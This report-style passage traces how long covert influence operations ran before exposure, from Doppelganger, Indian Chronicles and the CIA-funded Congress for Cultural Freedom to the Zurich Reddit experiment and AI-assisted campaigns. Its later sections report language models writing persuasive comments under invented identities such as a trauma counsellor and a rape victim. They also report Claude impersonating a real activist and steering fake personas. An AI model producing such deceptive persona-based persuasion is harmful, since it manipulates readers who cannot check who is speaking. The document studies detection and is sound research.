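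The campaign's end date also depends on what the name "Doppelganger" covers. EU DisinfoLab used it for a set of cloned websites and the accounts that promoted them. The German Foreign Office treats cloning as one technique among several, and Lyndell applies the name to the whole team, including its offline work. In this broader sense, the operation could continue even if nobody cloned another newspaper.

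### Whether publicity helps the operators

Few people seem to have believed the clones in 2022. Alaphilippe and colleagues found that most reactions on Facebook were fake likes the operators had bought, and that real users mocked the posts. One congratulated the author on earning an 800-rouble bonus. The researchers called the campaign a failure and advised its backers to reconsider their spending.

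The leaked files suggest why the backers continued to pay. According to Lyndell, SDA kept a folder called "Collection of publications on the work of the Doppelgänger group", intended for the Presidential Administration. It contained posts repeating a false story about yachts bought for President Zelensky's circle and articles debunking it. Leaked reports to the Kremlin from earlier years had also presented minor actions as successes, according to *Zachód pod ostrzałem Kremla. Wykradzione dokumenty to plany wojny kognitywnej*, an article by the Polish news site OKO.press.

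Critics of publicity can argue from this that exposure helps the operators. Officials in Moscow cannot easily tell whether a false article changed anyone's mind in Germany, but they can see that a German newspaper or ministry wrote about it. A debunking is then as useful to SDA as a repost, because both show that someone in the West noticed. The company can win another contract without persuading anybody and spend the money on more fake websites. EU DisinfoLab had suspected something similar in 2022. It thought the operators also wanted to show Western audiences that Russia could run such campaigns and that nobody could stop them.

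The folder is good evidence that SDA collected debunkings for its client, but weaker evidence that the debunkings influenced the client's decisions. It doesn't show whether the coverage impressed officials or whether they would have cut the budget without it. The yacht story would probably have impressed them anyway, since the American politicians JD Vance, Thom Tillis and Marjorie Taylor Greene had repeated it. SDA may also have claimed credit for someone else's work. The English version of the story appeared on DC Weekly, a fake news site founded by a former US Marine living in Russia, and a copy in SDA's folder does not prove that the company planted it.

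Der Spiegel told DW that it was normally very reluctant to report on copies of its website, because it did not want to send readers to people who were usually after money. In this case it decided that informing the public was more important.

Some people had already shared the false stories, and newspapers could not have undone that by staying silent. A local AfD politician shared a fake Bild article about the Ukrainian poll on 27 July 2022, and an anti-immigration page with almost 30,000 followers shared a fake Welt article a month later. In September, a Telegram channel that the campaign had advertised claimed that missiles meant for Ukraine had turned up on a ship in Bremen. According to CORRECTIV, Olga Petersen, an AfD politician in Hamburg, then submitted a question to the city's government about arms smuggling.

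Publication also let other groups extend the investigation. EU DisinfoLab learned about the campaign from t-online and passed the first addresses to Qurium, which found dozens more. A private warning from t-online might have led Meta to remove the accounts on its own platforms, but Meta did not control most of the clones or the Twitter accounts. Alaphilippe and colleagues published their technical evidence partly so that others could attribute the campaign, and Meta named the companies less than three months later.

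The critics' argument applies most clearly to coverage that exaggerates a campaign's influence, such as a headline about a troll army attacking Germany, which helps a company that wants to look powerful. A list of fake addresses is more useful to hosting companies and other investigators than to SDA, and reporting how few people responded gives SDA less to boast about. EU DisinfoLab's report listed 56 addresses and concluded that the campaign had convinced barely anyone, though SDA could still have put the report in the folder and left out that conclusion.

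## Indian, Iranian and American operations that lasted five years or more

A network run from Delhi operated for about 14 years before researchers exposed it. It used the names of organisations that had closed years earlier, so there was often nobody left to complain, whereas Doppelganger's operators copied newspapers whose staff could recognise a forgery. Iran's state broadcaster ran a smaller network on and off for about nine years, and people associated with the US military ran another for almost five. The longest delay was before the internet, when the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly paid for the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an association of writers and scholars, for nearly 16 years before a newspaper reported it.

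### A search for Russian propaganda

The Indian operation was discovered because one of its websites reprinted Russian material. The European Union's diplomatic service pointed out that EP Today, a supposed magazine about the European Parliament, was republishing articles from RT. EU DisinfoLab, the non-profit that later named Doppelganger, then investigated. According to The Wire's *EU Disinfo Lab Unearth 15-Year-Old Indian Disinformation Operation*, the researchers were looking for Russian disinformation but found websites and campaign groups linked to the Srivastava Group, a business in New Delhi.

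The magazine EP Today had been active in Brussels since 2006, according to Arab News' *15-year-old disinformation operation serving Indian interests, undermining Pakistan in EU*. EU DisinfoLab published its first report on the magazine on 22 October 2019. On 26 November, it described 265 supposed local news outlets spreading pro-Indian and anti-Pakistani stories. The November date is the better exposure date because that report showed a coordinated network rather than one misleading magazine.

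In 2020, the researchers returned to some websites and email addresses they had set aside and looked closely at the Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, an American group accredited to the United Nations. It had become inactive in the late 1970s and reappeared in 2005. Its former chairman, the legal scholar Louis Sohn, died in 2006 but supposedly attended a session of the UN Human Rights Council in 2007 and an event in Washington in 2011.

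*Indian Chronicles* (Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues, 2020), published on 9 December, tied at least ten UN-accredited organisations to the Srivastava family and counted more than 750 fake media outlets and 550 web addresses. It dated the start of the operation to 2005, a year before EP Today began.

The 15 years cited in headlines was the operation's age at the time of the second report. The operation began in 2005 and was first exposed in November 2019, after about 14 years. For the revived organisations, the gap was about 15 years, because the public learned of them only in December 2020.

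### From a Geneva meeting room to Indian readers

Accredited organisations can speak at meetings of the Human Rights Council in Geneva. The operators took over defunct ones, whatever their original purpose, and used them to criticise Pakistan. For example, the Canners International Permanent Committee, which dealt with the canned-food industry, ceased to exist in 2007. After its revival, it sent students living in Geneva to the UN to talk about Pakistan.

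In Brussels, groups created by the Srivastava Group took Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on trips to Kashmir, Bangladesh and the Maldives. A women's think tank in the network drafted parliamentary questions to the European Commission, and MEPs put their names to opinion articles in the network's magazines. ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, reported on the articles and the events in Geneva, often as if the magazines were independent. More than 500 fake local news sites in 95 countries helped reproduce the negative stories about Pakistan, although the intended readers were mostly in India.

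Someone who checked one of these stories would have found much of it true. A real MEP had signed the article, and a speaker had addressed a meeting in Geneva. The deception was about who had set up the magazine and the organisation, which few readers of a short news report would think to ask. Staff at the UN or the European Parliament were better placed to ask, but they had reason to trust an organisation already on the UN's list.

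### What the registration records prove

Machado and colleagues relied heavily on records of who had registered the websites. Global Voices' *European NGO uncovers a 15-year Indian disinformation campaign* (2020) reports that the network's leader, Ankit Srivastava, used his private or company email addresses to buy more than 400 domain names. Many of the sites dated from a time when people took less trouble to hide such details, so much of the evidence had probably been available for years before anyone looked for it.

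A registration record shows who bought a web address, but not who chose the message or whether anyone else was paying. Machado and colleagues attribute the operation to the Srivastava Group and mention "Indian stakeholders", but don't name a government agency. ANI's reports repeatedly gave the network's material a larger audience, but a news agency can do this either knowingly or because its editors don't check their sources.

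Some of the people named in the report objected. Paulo Casaca, a former MEP, published a reply with the South Asia Democratic Forum, one of the groups Machado and colleagues linked to the network. He called parts of the report unsubstantiated and questioned the researchers' motives. EU DisinfoLab corrected two sentences and updated a footnote but stood by its findings. It noted that he had not disputed the main link, which was that the forum's website was registered with an email address used across the network.

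The operators adapted after the first exposure. Two of their outlets, Times of Geneva and 4 News Agency, stopped operating, but EP Today reappeared as EU Chronicle, and 11 MEPs wrote or endorsed articles for it in less than six months. Machado and colleagues suggest that the affected institutions' silence may have allowed the operation to reinvent itself. EU DisinfoLab was still following the network in early 2023. Its *#BadSources* (2023) began when one of its researchers revisited the website of a supposed Canadian think tank that the organisation had already exposed.

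### Iran's state broadcaster, 2011 to 2020

On 5 May 2020, Facebook announced that it had removed 118 Pages, 389 Facebook accounts, 27 Groups and six Instagram accounts. Facebook's *April 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) linked them to Iran's state broadcaster, the Islamic Republic of Iran Broadcasting Corporation (IRIB). The operators posed as local charities and independent news outlets in countries from Bosnia to Zimbabwe, and sometimes reused material from Iranian state media.

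Facebook gave some of the names to Graphika before the takedown. *Iran's Broadcaster: Inauthentic Behavior* (Nimmo, Eib, Ronzaud and colleagues, 2020) found that parts of the network had been briefly active in 2011, so the detection lag was about nine years. In early 2012 the operators used fake accounts, memes and cartoons to support Ron Paul and attack Mitt Romney in the Republican presidential primaries. In 2014 they supported Scottish independence before the referendum. From 2017 they focused increasingly on African countries.

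The nine-year figure overstates how long this network influenced anyone undisturbed, because its activity was sporadic, some accounts seem to have been experiments, and the operators soon gave up on the American and Scottish campaigns, which had no measurable success. The public learned of the 2012 campaign years after it ended. The delay still mattered because Americans knew of no case of a foreign government using fake accounts in their elections when the Internet Research Agency began its own American project in 2014.

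The lag also depends on whether earlier takedowns concerned the same operation. In August 2018 Facebook removed accounts connected to Press TV, the broadcaster's English-language channel. DFRLab's *Facebook Dismantled Iranian Influence Operation* describes pages Facebook removed in March 2019 that were tied to Pars Today, another arm of the broadcaster. Facebook's investigators found the 2020 network partly through its links to these and other removals.

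Nathaniel Gleicher, Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, spoke of "substantial connections" with earlier Iranian campaigns but said it was too early to tell whether the broadcaster was directly responsible for them (*Facebook says it dismantles disinformation network tied to Iran's state media*, a Reuters report carried by Firstpost). If the August 2018 accounts belonged to the same operation, it was first exposed after about seven years instead of nine.

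The network started long before Facebook had a team looking for it. The company's automated systems had disabled some of the Iranian accounts, but no one had announced a connection between them. The network also did little to attract attention. Most of its accounts and Pages had followers in the hundreds or low thousands, and its operators spent only about $1,600 on advertisements.

The link to the broadcaster rests mainly on Facebook's private records. Graphika could confirm that the accounts behaved like other Iranian operations, but that alone would not have shown which Iranian organisation ran them.

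### The pro-American accounts

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. They gave some of the data to outside researchers, and Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Unheard Voice* (2022) on 24 August. The oldest covert account, aimed at Afghanistan, began tweeting in October 2017, so the detection lag is four years and ten months.

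Much of that figure comes from a single account. Most of the other accounts in the Afghan group became active in 2019, and Graphika and Stanford describe a series of campaigns rather than one operation. The Arabic-language accounts started in early 2018, the Central Asian ones started in June 2020, and the Persian ones posted most of their tweets from November 2020 onward. If each group was a separate campaign, the lags before exposure range from less than two years to almost five.

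The operators invented news outlets and gave their personas computer-generated faces. Their posts praised American aid and criticised Russia, China and Iran. In March 2022 one Afghan account claimed that relatives of dead refugees had received their bodies from Iran with organs missing, and linked to a website sponsored by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the region. But four Persian accounts supported Iranian hardliners, and the researchers could not explain why.

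Very few people responded. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts and Pages had more than 1,000 followers. Two videos reached hundreds of thousands of viewers on Facebook, but one was a nonpolitical report about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert.

### An account that once named its owner

The posting times showed that the accounts were coordinated. Accounts in the Afghan and Central Asian groups usually posted at intervals of about 15 or 30 minutes, almost always in the first second of a minute, as scheduling software might. Supposedly independent accounts also published identical posts within minutes of one another.

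Neither this pattern nor the content was enough to identify who ran the operation. The operators translated press releases from American embassies into Russian, and one of their fake outlets, Dariche News, mentioned CENTCOM in at least 50 articles, but any admirer of the United States could have done the same.

A Twitter account with the Arabic name "Discoverer" provided a better clue. Its profile read "always in the service of Iraqis and Arabs" and showed a computer-generated face. A Facebook Page in the covert network used the same name and face to pose as an Iraqi man. Archived copies of the Twitter profile from before May 2021 listed its location as Florida, where CENTCOM has its headquarters, and openly identified the account as the command's. Even so, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory could not determine how the military's open accounts were related to the covert ones.

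At first neither company named an organisation. Twitter listed the United States and Great Britain as the presumed countries of origin, while Meta listed only the United States. In September, Nakashima reported in The Washington Post's *Pentagon opens sweeping review of clandestine psychological operations* that the Defense Department had ordered an audit of its clandestine information work after the takedowns. The department's spokesman confirmed a review but would not say whether the military ran the accounts, according to AFP's *Is the Pentagon using Twitter for disinformation?* (2022).

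Two months later, in November, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) linked the company's part of the network to "individuals associated with the US military" and added that the network had posted mainly during American business hours. The attribution lag is therefore five years and one month. As when it linked Spamouflage to the Chinese police, Meta did not publish its technical evidence or name a unit. The people involved could have been soldiers, civilian staff or contractors, and Meta did not establish who had approved their work.

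Meta found the network through its own investigation, after its automated systems had disabled some of the accounts. Outside researchers had published little that might have alerted Meta sooner, because most of them studied Russia, China and Iran.

### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The CIA's operation began with a conference of anti-communist intellectuals in West Berlin in June 1950. The agency secretly paid for the meeting and then for a permanent organisation in Paris, the Congress for Cultural Freedom, which held conferences, arranged concerts and supported magazines in several languages. Michael Josselson, who managed the Congress until 1967, was a CIA officer.

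Most of what the public saw of the Congress was genuine. The philosophers Karl Jaspers and Bertrand Russell were honorary chairmen, and the poet Stephen Spender co-edited *Encounter*, its London magazine. Contributors generally wrote what they believed, and many did not know where the money came from. The CIA wanted to help a non-communist left that already existed, so choosing suitable people mattered more than telling them what to write.

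The CIA passed money to the Congress for Cultural Freedom through foundations, some of which existed only on paper, while others were genuine charities that agreed to forward a grant. The Farfield Foundation, led by the wealthy businessman Julius Fleischmann, appeared to be a private patron of the arts, so a contributor who asked about the Congress's funding could get a believable answer.

The arrangement began to be exposed in August 1964, when Wright Patman, a Texas congressman investigating tax-exempt foundations, revealed that the CIA had used a New York charity, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, to pass on money. He also named eight foundations that had apparently supplied the money. In September the American magazine *The Nation* asked whether the agency should be financing conferences on cultural freedom and magazines of opinion in London. Good evidence supported this public doubt, but the magazine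 raised it only as a question, and the CIA continued to fund the Congress.

*The New York Times* reported on 27 April 1966, in a series about the CIA, that the agency had supported the Congress and that *Encounter* had benefited indirectly. This report counts as both the exposure and the attribution, and it came 15 years and 10 months after the Berlin conference. Four Americans, including the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and the historian Arthur Schlesinger, replied in a letter to the newspaper that the Congress was independent, but they did not deny that it had received CIA money.

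In February 1967 the magazine *Ramparts* revealed that the CIA had funded the main American students' union. Reporters then used the foundations' tax filings to trace other payments. They could look for a charity that received a grant from a known CIA front and soon gave a similar sum to an organisation abroad. The Congress was one of the organisations that received money this way. In May Josselson admitted to the Congress's governing assembly that the organisation had been connected to the CIA. The same month Thomas Braden, a former CIA official, wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the agency had placed one agent in the Congress and that another had become an editor of *Encounter*. Spender resigned from *Encounter*.

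The editors of *Encounter* always insisted that nobody told them what to print, and much of what the magazine published supports their claim. But in 1958 it turned down an essay by Dwight Macdonald that harshly criticized American life, after the Paris office of the Congress for Cultural Freedom objected. The CIA's choice of whom to fund also gave some writers a platform that others lacked. Readers could not take this into account while they believed that the money came from private donors.

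### Why these operations lasted

| Operation | First known activity | Exposure | Exposed by | Main evidence | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Chronicles | 2005 | 26 November 2019 | EU DisinfoLab | Website registrations | About 14 years |
| Iranian broadcaster's network | 2011 | 5 May 2020 | Facebook | Private account records | About 9 years |
| Pro-American accounts | October 2017 | 24 August 2022 | Twitter, Meta, Graphika and Stanford | Account data, posting patterns and archived profiles | 4 years 10 months |
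| Congress for Cultural Freedom | June 1950 | 27 April 1966 | *The New York Times* | Press inquiries, later foundations' tax filings | 15 years 10 months |

The two longest operations, run by the CIA and the Srivastava Group, both worked through real people and institutions. Platforms can remove fake personas, but Spender and the MEPs were real people, and a rule against fake accounts, such as Meta's, would have caught very little of the Congress's work. Neither operation depended on social media accounts, so no company held records that would have revealed the whole operation.

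Investigators also found both operations while looking for something else. Patman was investigating tax exemptions, and EU DisinfoLab expected to find a Russian operation. The tax filings and website registrations had existed for years, but nobody had much reason to compare them. If EP Today had not reprinted articles from RT, the Indian network might have run for several more years.

The Iranian and American networks relied on large platforms, and the companies found the networks once they had staff to search for such activity. The networks survived until then partly because hardly anyone read them, which also protected Secondary Infektion. Obscurity can't explain the other two cases, since *Encounter* was one of the best-known magazines of its kind and ANI's reports reached a large Indian audience.

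However, real institutions are expensive. The CIA had to pay for offices, printers, salaries and travel, and the Srivastava Group had to send people to Geneva and take politicians to Kashmir. Such spending leaves records with banks, tax offices and suppliers, and the people involved may later talk.

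## The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit: AI persuasion that users did not notice

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began using a few dozen Reddit accounts to post comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a forum where people ask others to argue with them. They did not tell the forum's users or moderators at the time. The experiment ran for about four months and became public in April 2025, after the researchers themselves had told the moderators about it.

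### From a new post to a reply

The forum had almost four million users. Someone posts an opinion and others reply with objections. If a reply leads the poster to reconsider, the poster gives it a "delta". The researchers used deltas to measure persuasion. The forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge some part of the post, so the AI comments appeared where people expected strangers to disagree with them.

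*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, describes the procedure. A model first filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions:

- In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text.
- In the personalised condition, they also received a guess at the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Another model had made the guess from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
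- In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas in the past.

The first two conditions used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. For each post, the software generated 16 candidate replies, and a model picked the best one in a knockout tournament. A researcher read every comment before it was posted. One of the researchers' accounts then posted the winning reply after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours, presumably so that the replies would not arrive suspiciously fast.

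The instructions for the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the wording.

Many of the comments also included an invented biography. The moderators' announcement, which the AI Incident Database republished as *META* (2025), lists comments written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments, of which 42.9% claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person. They checked 100 of these labels by hand and found no systematic errors. Only 3.9% of the comments cited formal qualifications, while 64.7% appealed to personal experience, which other users could hardly check.

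### What the deltas measured

The draft gives these persuasion rates:

| Source of the comments | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments therefore received deltas three to six times as often as human ones. The results for personalised and generic comments are too close to tell apart, so the experiment provides no good evidence that profiling the users helped.

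The sample is a reason for caution because the researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding those that were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters would have been unusually open to persuasion. The researchers do not say whether they applied the same exclusion to the human comments.

The researchers later reported totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas for the whole experiment, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's first report. That is just under 8%, less than half the draft's best rate but almost three times the human rate. This figure isn't directly comparable with the draft's, since the total may include comments that Reddit had hidden and comments on deleted posts.

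The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the 3% figure covers direct replies from everyone on the forum, including careless ones, while each AI comment had been chosen over 15 alternatives. A comparison in the draft with users who had already earned at least 30 deltas partly addresses this, and the personalised comments did better than about 98% of those users. But some of the models' advantage may have come from lying, such as falsely claiming to be a trauma counsellor, which an honest user could not do. The experiment had no condition without invented identities to test this.

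A delta also records only that someone acknowledged a good argument on a forum that encourages such acknowledgements, and nobody asked those users a month later what they believed. In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025), two University of Melbourne researchers add that the study did not control for bots, so some of the users who changed their minds may have been other language models.

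### What outsiders can still check

Nobody outside the team can recalculate the rates, mainly because of the dispute over the experiment's ethics. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. When the moderators learned of the experiment, they filed a complaint and asked the university to prevent publication. The university initially replied that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the affair became public and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish the results and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

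The draft therefore never went through peer review. It was no longer public by 30 April 2025, but Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a copy the site had downloaded. Reddit removed the comments and later let the moderators release an archive of them. It lets outsiders study what the accounts wrote, but Jaidka and Ahmed note that it does not identify the model or condition behind each comment. The archive has about 250 fewer comments than the researchers' total.

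### Who noticed what

Reddit's automated systems detected some of the accounts early. The researchers said they started with 34 accounts and that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within the first two weeks, according to the Washington Post article *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). A shadow-banned account can still view the forum, but other users can't see its posts. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, confirmed only that the company had detected "many of these fake accounts".

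Reddit blocked 62% of the accounts but, according to 404 Media, did not know about the experiment until afterwards. The researchers attributed the bans to spam filters. It isn't clear what triggered the filters, which may have reacted to how the accounts were created or connected rather than to the content of the comments. Facebook's automated systems had similarly disabled some of the Iranian broadcaster's accounts long before anyone announced that they were connected.

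The other 13 accounts kept posting. Together they averaged 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that received about 7,000, so roughly one comment in every 500 was an AI comment from the experiment. Reddit had not removed these accounts when the moderators listed them on 26 April 2025, more than four months after it banned the other 21.

According to the draft, the forum's users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". The researchers made this claim while the experiment was still running, and they could read public replies to their comments but not private reports to the moderators. Users may also have kept their suspicions to themselves for fear of breaking the forum's Rule 3, since the moderators had to reassure them in the announcement that discussing the fake accounts would not break it. The lack of complaints in ordinary threads is therefore weaker evidence that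 users noticed nothing than it would be on a forum where people freely accuse each other of being bots.

The moderators said they did not know about the experiment while it was running and learned of it from the researchers' message, which listed the accounts. Alpert and Adams credit the moderators with a thorough investigation and suggest that Reddit might not have acted without it. The moderators may well have investigated after receiving the message, but they did not discover the accounts.

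Other research makes it plausible that readers would miss the comments. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), participants correctly identified 43% of posts that a language model had altered and 67% of those written by people. The participants knew they were looking for AI, whereas the forum's users had no such warning. However, models wrote the experiment's comments from scratch, and such text may be easier to recognise than a human post that a model has edited.

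Users also had little chance to compare the experiment's comments with one another. The 1,532 comments in the archive appeared in 1,515 threads, so nearly all of the threads contained only one. Each comment answered a particular post in new words, whereas Spamouflage's operators exposed themselves by publishing the same text hundreds of times.

Across the archive, about three-quarters of the comments appeal to outside sources such as laws or research, and half are between 200 and 256 words long. Jaidka and Ahmed think that the frequent claims to authority distinguish the comments from human ones, but they compared them with earlier studies of the forum rather than with human replies in the same threads. They also already knew which accounts to examine, while a suspicious user would first have had to find those accounts among millions.

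### A delay that the researchers ended

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told the forum's users on 26 April, 40 days after the researchers had written to them. Their announcement counts as both the exposure and the attribution because it named the University of Zurich. The moderators agreed not to publish the researchers' names.

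The draft gives only November 2024 as the start of the experiment, so the detection lag was between just under five months and just under six. More than a month of this came after the researchers had told the moderators about the experiment but before the public learned of it.

Jaidka and Ahmed write in their abstract that an ethical backlash halted the experiment, but the dates in their paper show that the researchers had finished posting before they contacted anyone. The researchers had also promised in the draft to disclose the experiment once it was over. They disclosed it on their own schedule, and the backlash then stopped them from publishing the results.

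This makes the figure different from most of the earlier ones. T-online exposed Doppelganger after three to four months because its staff had found a forgery. Reddit's users did not find anything, so the four months or so of posting are only a minimum for how long the experiment could have gone undetected. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Had the experiment continued, a user might have recognised one of the accounts in April, or the researchers might have run out of money or interest before anyone noticed.

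### How a political campaign would differ

The experiment was unusually hard to notice, partly because the models argued against whatever each poster believed, so the accounts had no common message. A political campaign has to repeat its position, and investigators can search for accounts that share it, as they did with the attacks on Guo Wengui. The experiment also took place on a forum where users had asked for counterarguments, so a long rebuttal from a stranger might look less suspicious there than under a family photograph or a local news story.

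The experiment also used only thirteen accounts, too few to sway an election. A campaign with thousands would leave many more traces in a platform's records, such as shared internet connections and accounts created at the same time. Reddit blocked most of the researchers' accounts even at this small scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers can miss individual AI comments than that a large network could escape a platform's investigators.

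On the other hand, the researchers planned from the start to reveal the experiment, so they had little reason to work out why Reddit had banned 21 of their accounts or to build better ones. Operators who wanted to stay hidden could learn from each ban and try again, and they would not write to the moderators after four months, as the researchers did. The states and companies that have used language models in covert campaigns had stronger reasons to hide, and they also had messages to repeat.

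## State and commercial campaigns that used language models

From 2024 onward, researchers and AI companies exposed several covert campaigns that used generative AI, usually language models that wrote the posts. The six campaigns with reasonably firm dates ran for four to 18 months before anyone described them publicly. Unlike the Zurich researchers, their operators did not come forward.

### Automated replies to American politicians

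The earliest of the six campaigns supported conservative candidates and causes in the United States. Its first known post appeared on X on 23 January 2024. In the Clemson University study *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) counted at least 686 accounts and more than 130,000 posts by September.

The accounts only replied to posts by real users, and a language model tailored each reply to the post it answered. They promoted Donald Trump, attacked four Democratic senators, and also took sides in two Republican primaries. Many other replies were about sport, probably to make the accounts look normal.

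Linvill and Warren dated their report 30 September 2024, which gives a detection lag of just over eight months. Their key findings put the start of the operation in March instead, which would shorten the lag to six or seven months.

The researchers learned much about the network from mistakes in the operators' software. Some replies included the model's notes on its instructions, so anyone could see which model the operators used and which position it had to take, but not who the operators were. Linvill and Warren thought the network was too large and too technically sophisticated to be the work of a lone enthusiast. They also doubted that a foreign state would care about a congressional primary in Arizona or a voter identification law in North Carolina, and suspected a domestic campaign.

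By mid-September the posts had received only 3,131 likes, about one for every 40 posts, and the accounts had an average of 24 followers, most of them apparently fake. However, people who read a senator's post may also read the replies, and a typical reply had several dozen views. If that held for all 130,000 posts, X displayed the network's messages several million times, though often to the same people. Linvill nevertheless told reporters that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024).

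### PRISONBREAK

Linvill's team also found the first 37 accounts of a network that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts posted at the same hours, shared identical strings of hashtags and used X's website rather than its more common mobile apps. Linvill passed them to the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital threats to human rights. Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues (2025) described more than 50 accounts in *We Say You Want a Revolution* and named the network PRISONBREAK.

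The operators created the accounts in 2023 but left almost all of them silent until January 2025. The Citizen Lab published its report on 2 October 2025, eight to nine months after the posting began and at least 21 months after the accounts' creation. The shorter figure is the better measure of detection lag because a silent account cannot influence anyone. The longer one shows that operators can prepare a network well in advance without anyone reporting it.

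This network's best-known use of AI was a fake video of the bombing of Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Israel bombed the prison on 23 June 2025. At 12:05, while the strikes were still under way, a PRISONBREAK account posted an AI-generated video of the entrance exploding. Several international news outlets republished it as real. BBC Persian later identified it as fake but did not expose the accounts behind it.

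The timing helped investigators identify a likely sponsor. Someone who heard about the bombing from the news could hardly have produced the video so quickly, so the operators probably knew about the strike beforehand. Fittarelli and colleagues thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working under its close supervision, but they could not say which agency.

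One post calling on people to go to the prison and free the inmates received 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Similar posts from the other accounts got almost no response. The operators may have paid to promote some of their content, so the view counts do not show how many people were interested.

### What a model provider can see

Clemson and the Citizen Lab had to wait until the operators posted something. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which run language models on their own servers, can also examine the requests that users send to those models. Operators may ask a model for a plan, instructions for staff and a first batch of posts before they do anything on social media.

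Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its model Claude. The company says it may see an operation while people are still building it, but cannot follow it once the content leaves Claude. Its investigators then rely on public searches and information from other companies to find out what happened next.

A commercial service was one of the first cases to show the value of an AI company's access to how its model is used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (23 April 2025) describes an operator who ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for paying clients. Claude wrote replies and decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Only Anthropic could see that a model had chosen these actions, although Facebook could see the resulting likes and comments.

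The operator preferred long-lived accounts and moderate opinions to viral posts, according to The Hacker News (2025). This probably gave other users less reason to complain. The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, but Anthropic does not say how many of the people behind them replied or changed their minds. Anthropic also gives no start date, so the detection lag cannot be calculated and this case is not one of the six.

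Requests to a model can also reveal deception in private messages. Anthropic linked another operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition movement. The operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and then message his contacts in his name. Researchers uncovered Secondary Infektion by comparing public posts, a method that would not have revealed these conversations.

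A third operator used Claude to write testimony for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither mention the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic linked the work to Emirati officials with high confidence but could not confirm that the testimony reached its intended audience. The Indian network had supplied speakers to the Council for years before anyone exposed it, but in the Emirati case Anthropic could read the drafts and instructions.

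Of the nine operations, the one with the best-documented dates was a network of about 70 fake news websites that Anthropic traced to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Someone in France registered the web addresses within a ten-week period in mid-2025. The operators used Claude to rewrite real news stories with different political slants for different countries, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. These matching articles and the sites' shared hosting helped Anthropic connect the sites to a single operator.

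Anthropic writes that it disrupted this network early, before it could build a real audience, and most of the articles it found had attracted little response. But Anthropic's report covers bans from December 2025 onward, so the network had been online for several months before the company stopped it. The public learned of it in September 2026, about 15 months after the operators set up the sites.

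### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest example of what prompts can add to a platform's records. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and later became prime minister. The user wanted to spread negative comments about her, accuse her of far-right sympathies and stir up anger over American tariffs. The draft plan also included emailing Japanese politicians while posing as foreign residents.

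The model refused to help. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report mentioned a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, where it had begun to appear in late October. Many of the accounts using it were created in the same weeks.

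According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The platforms could therefore recognise the accounts as fake, but they could see only new accounts mocking a politician, not the plan, the proposed emails or the claim that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for help. OpenAI published the connection on 25 February 2026, four months after the hashtag appeared.

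The campaign had hardly any audience. The most popular meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv had 108 views, and none of the YouTube videos had more than four.

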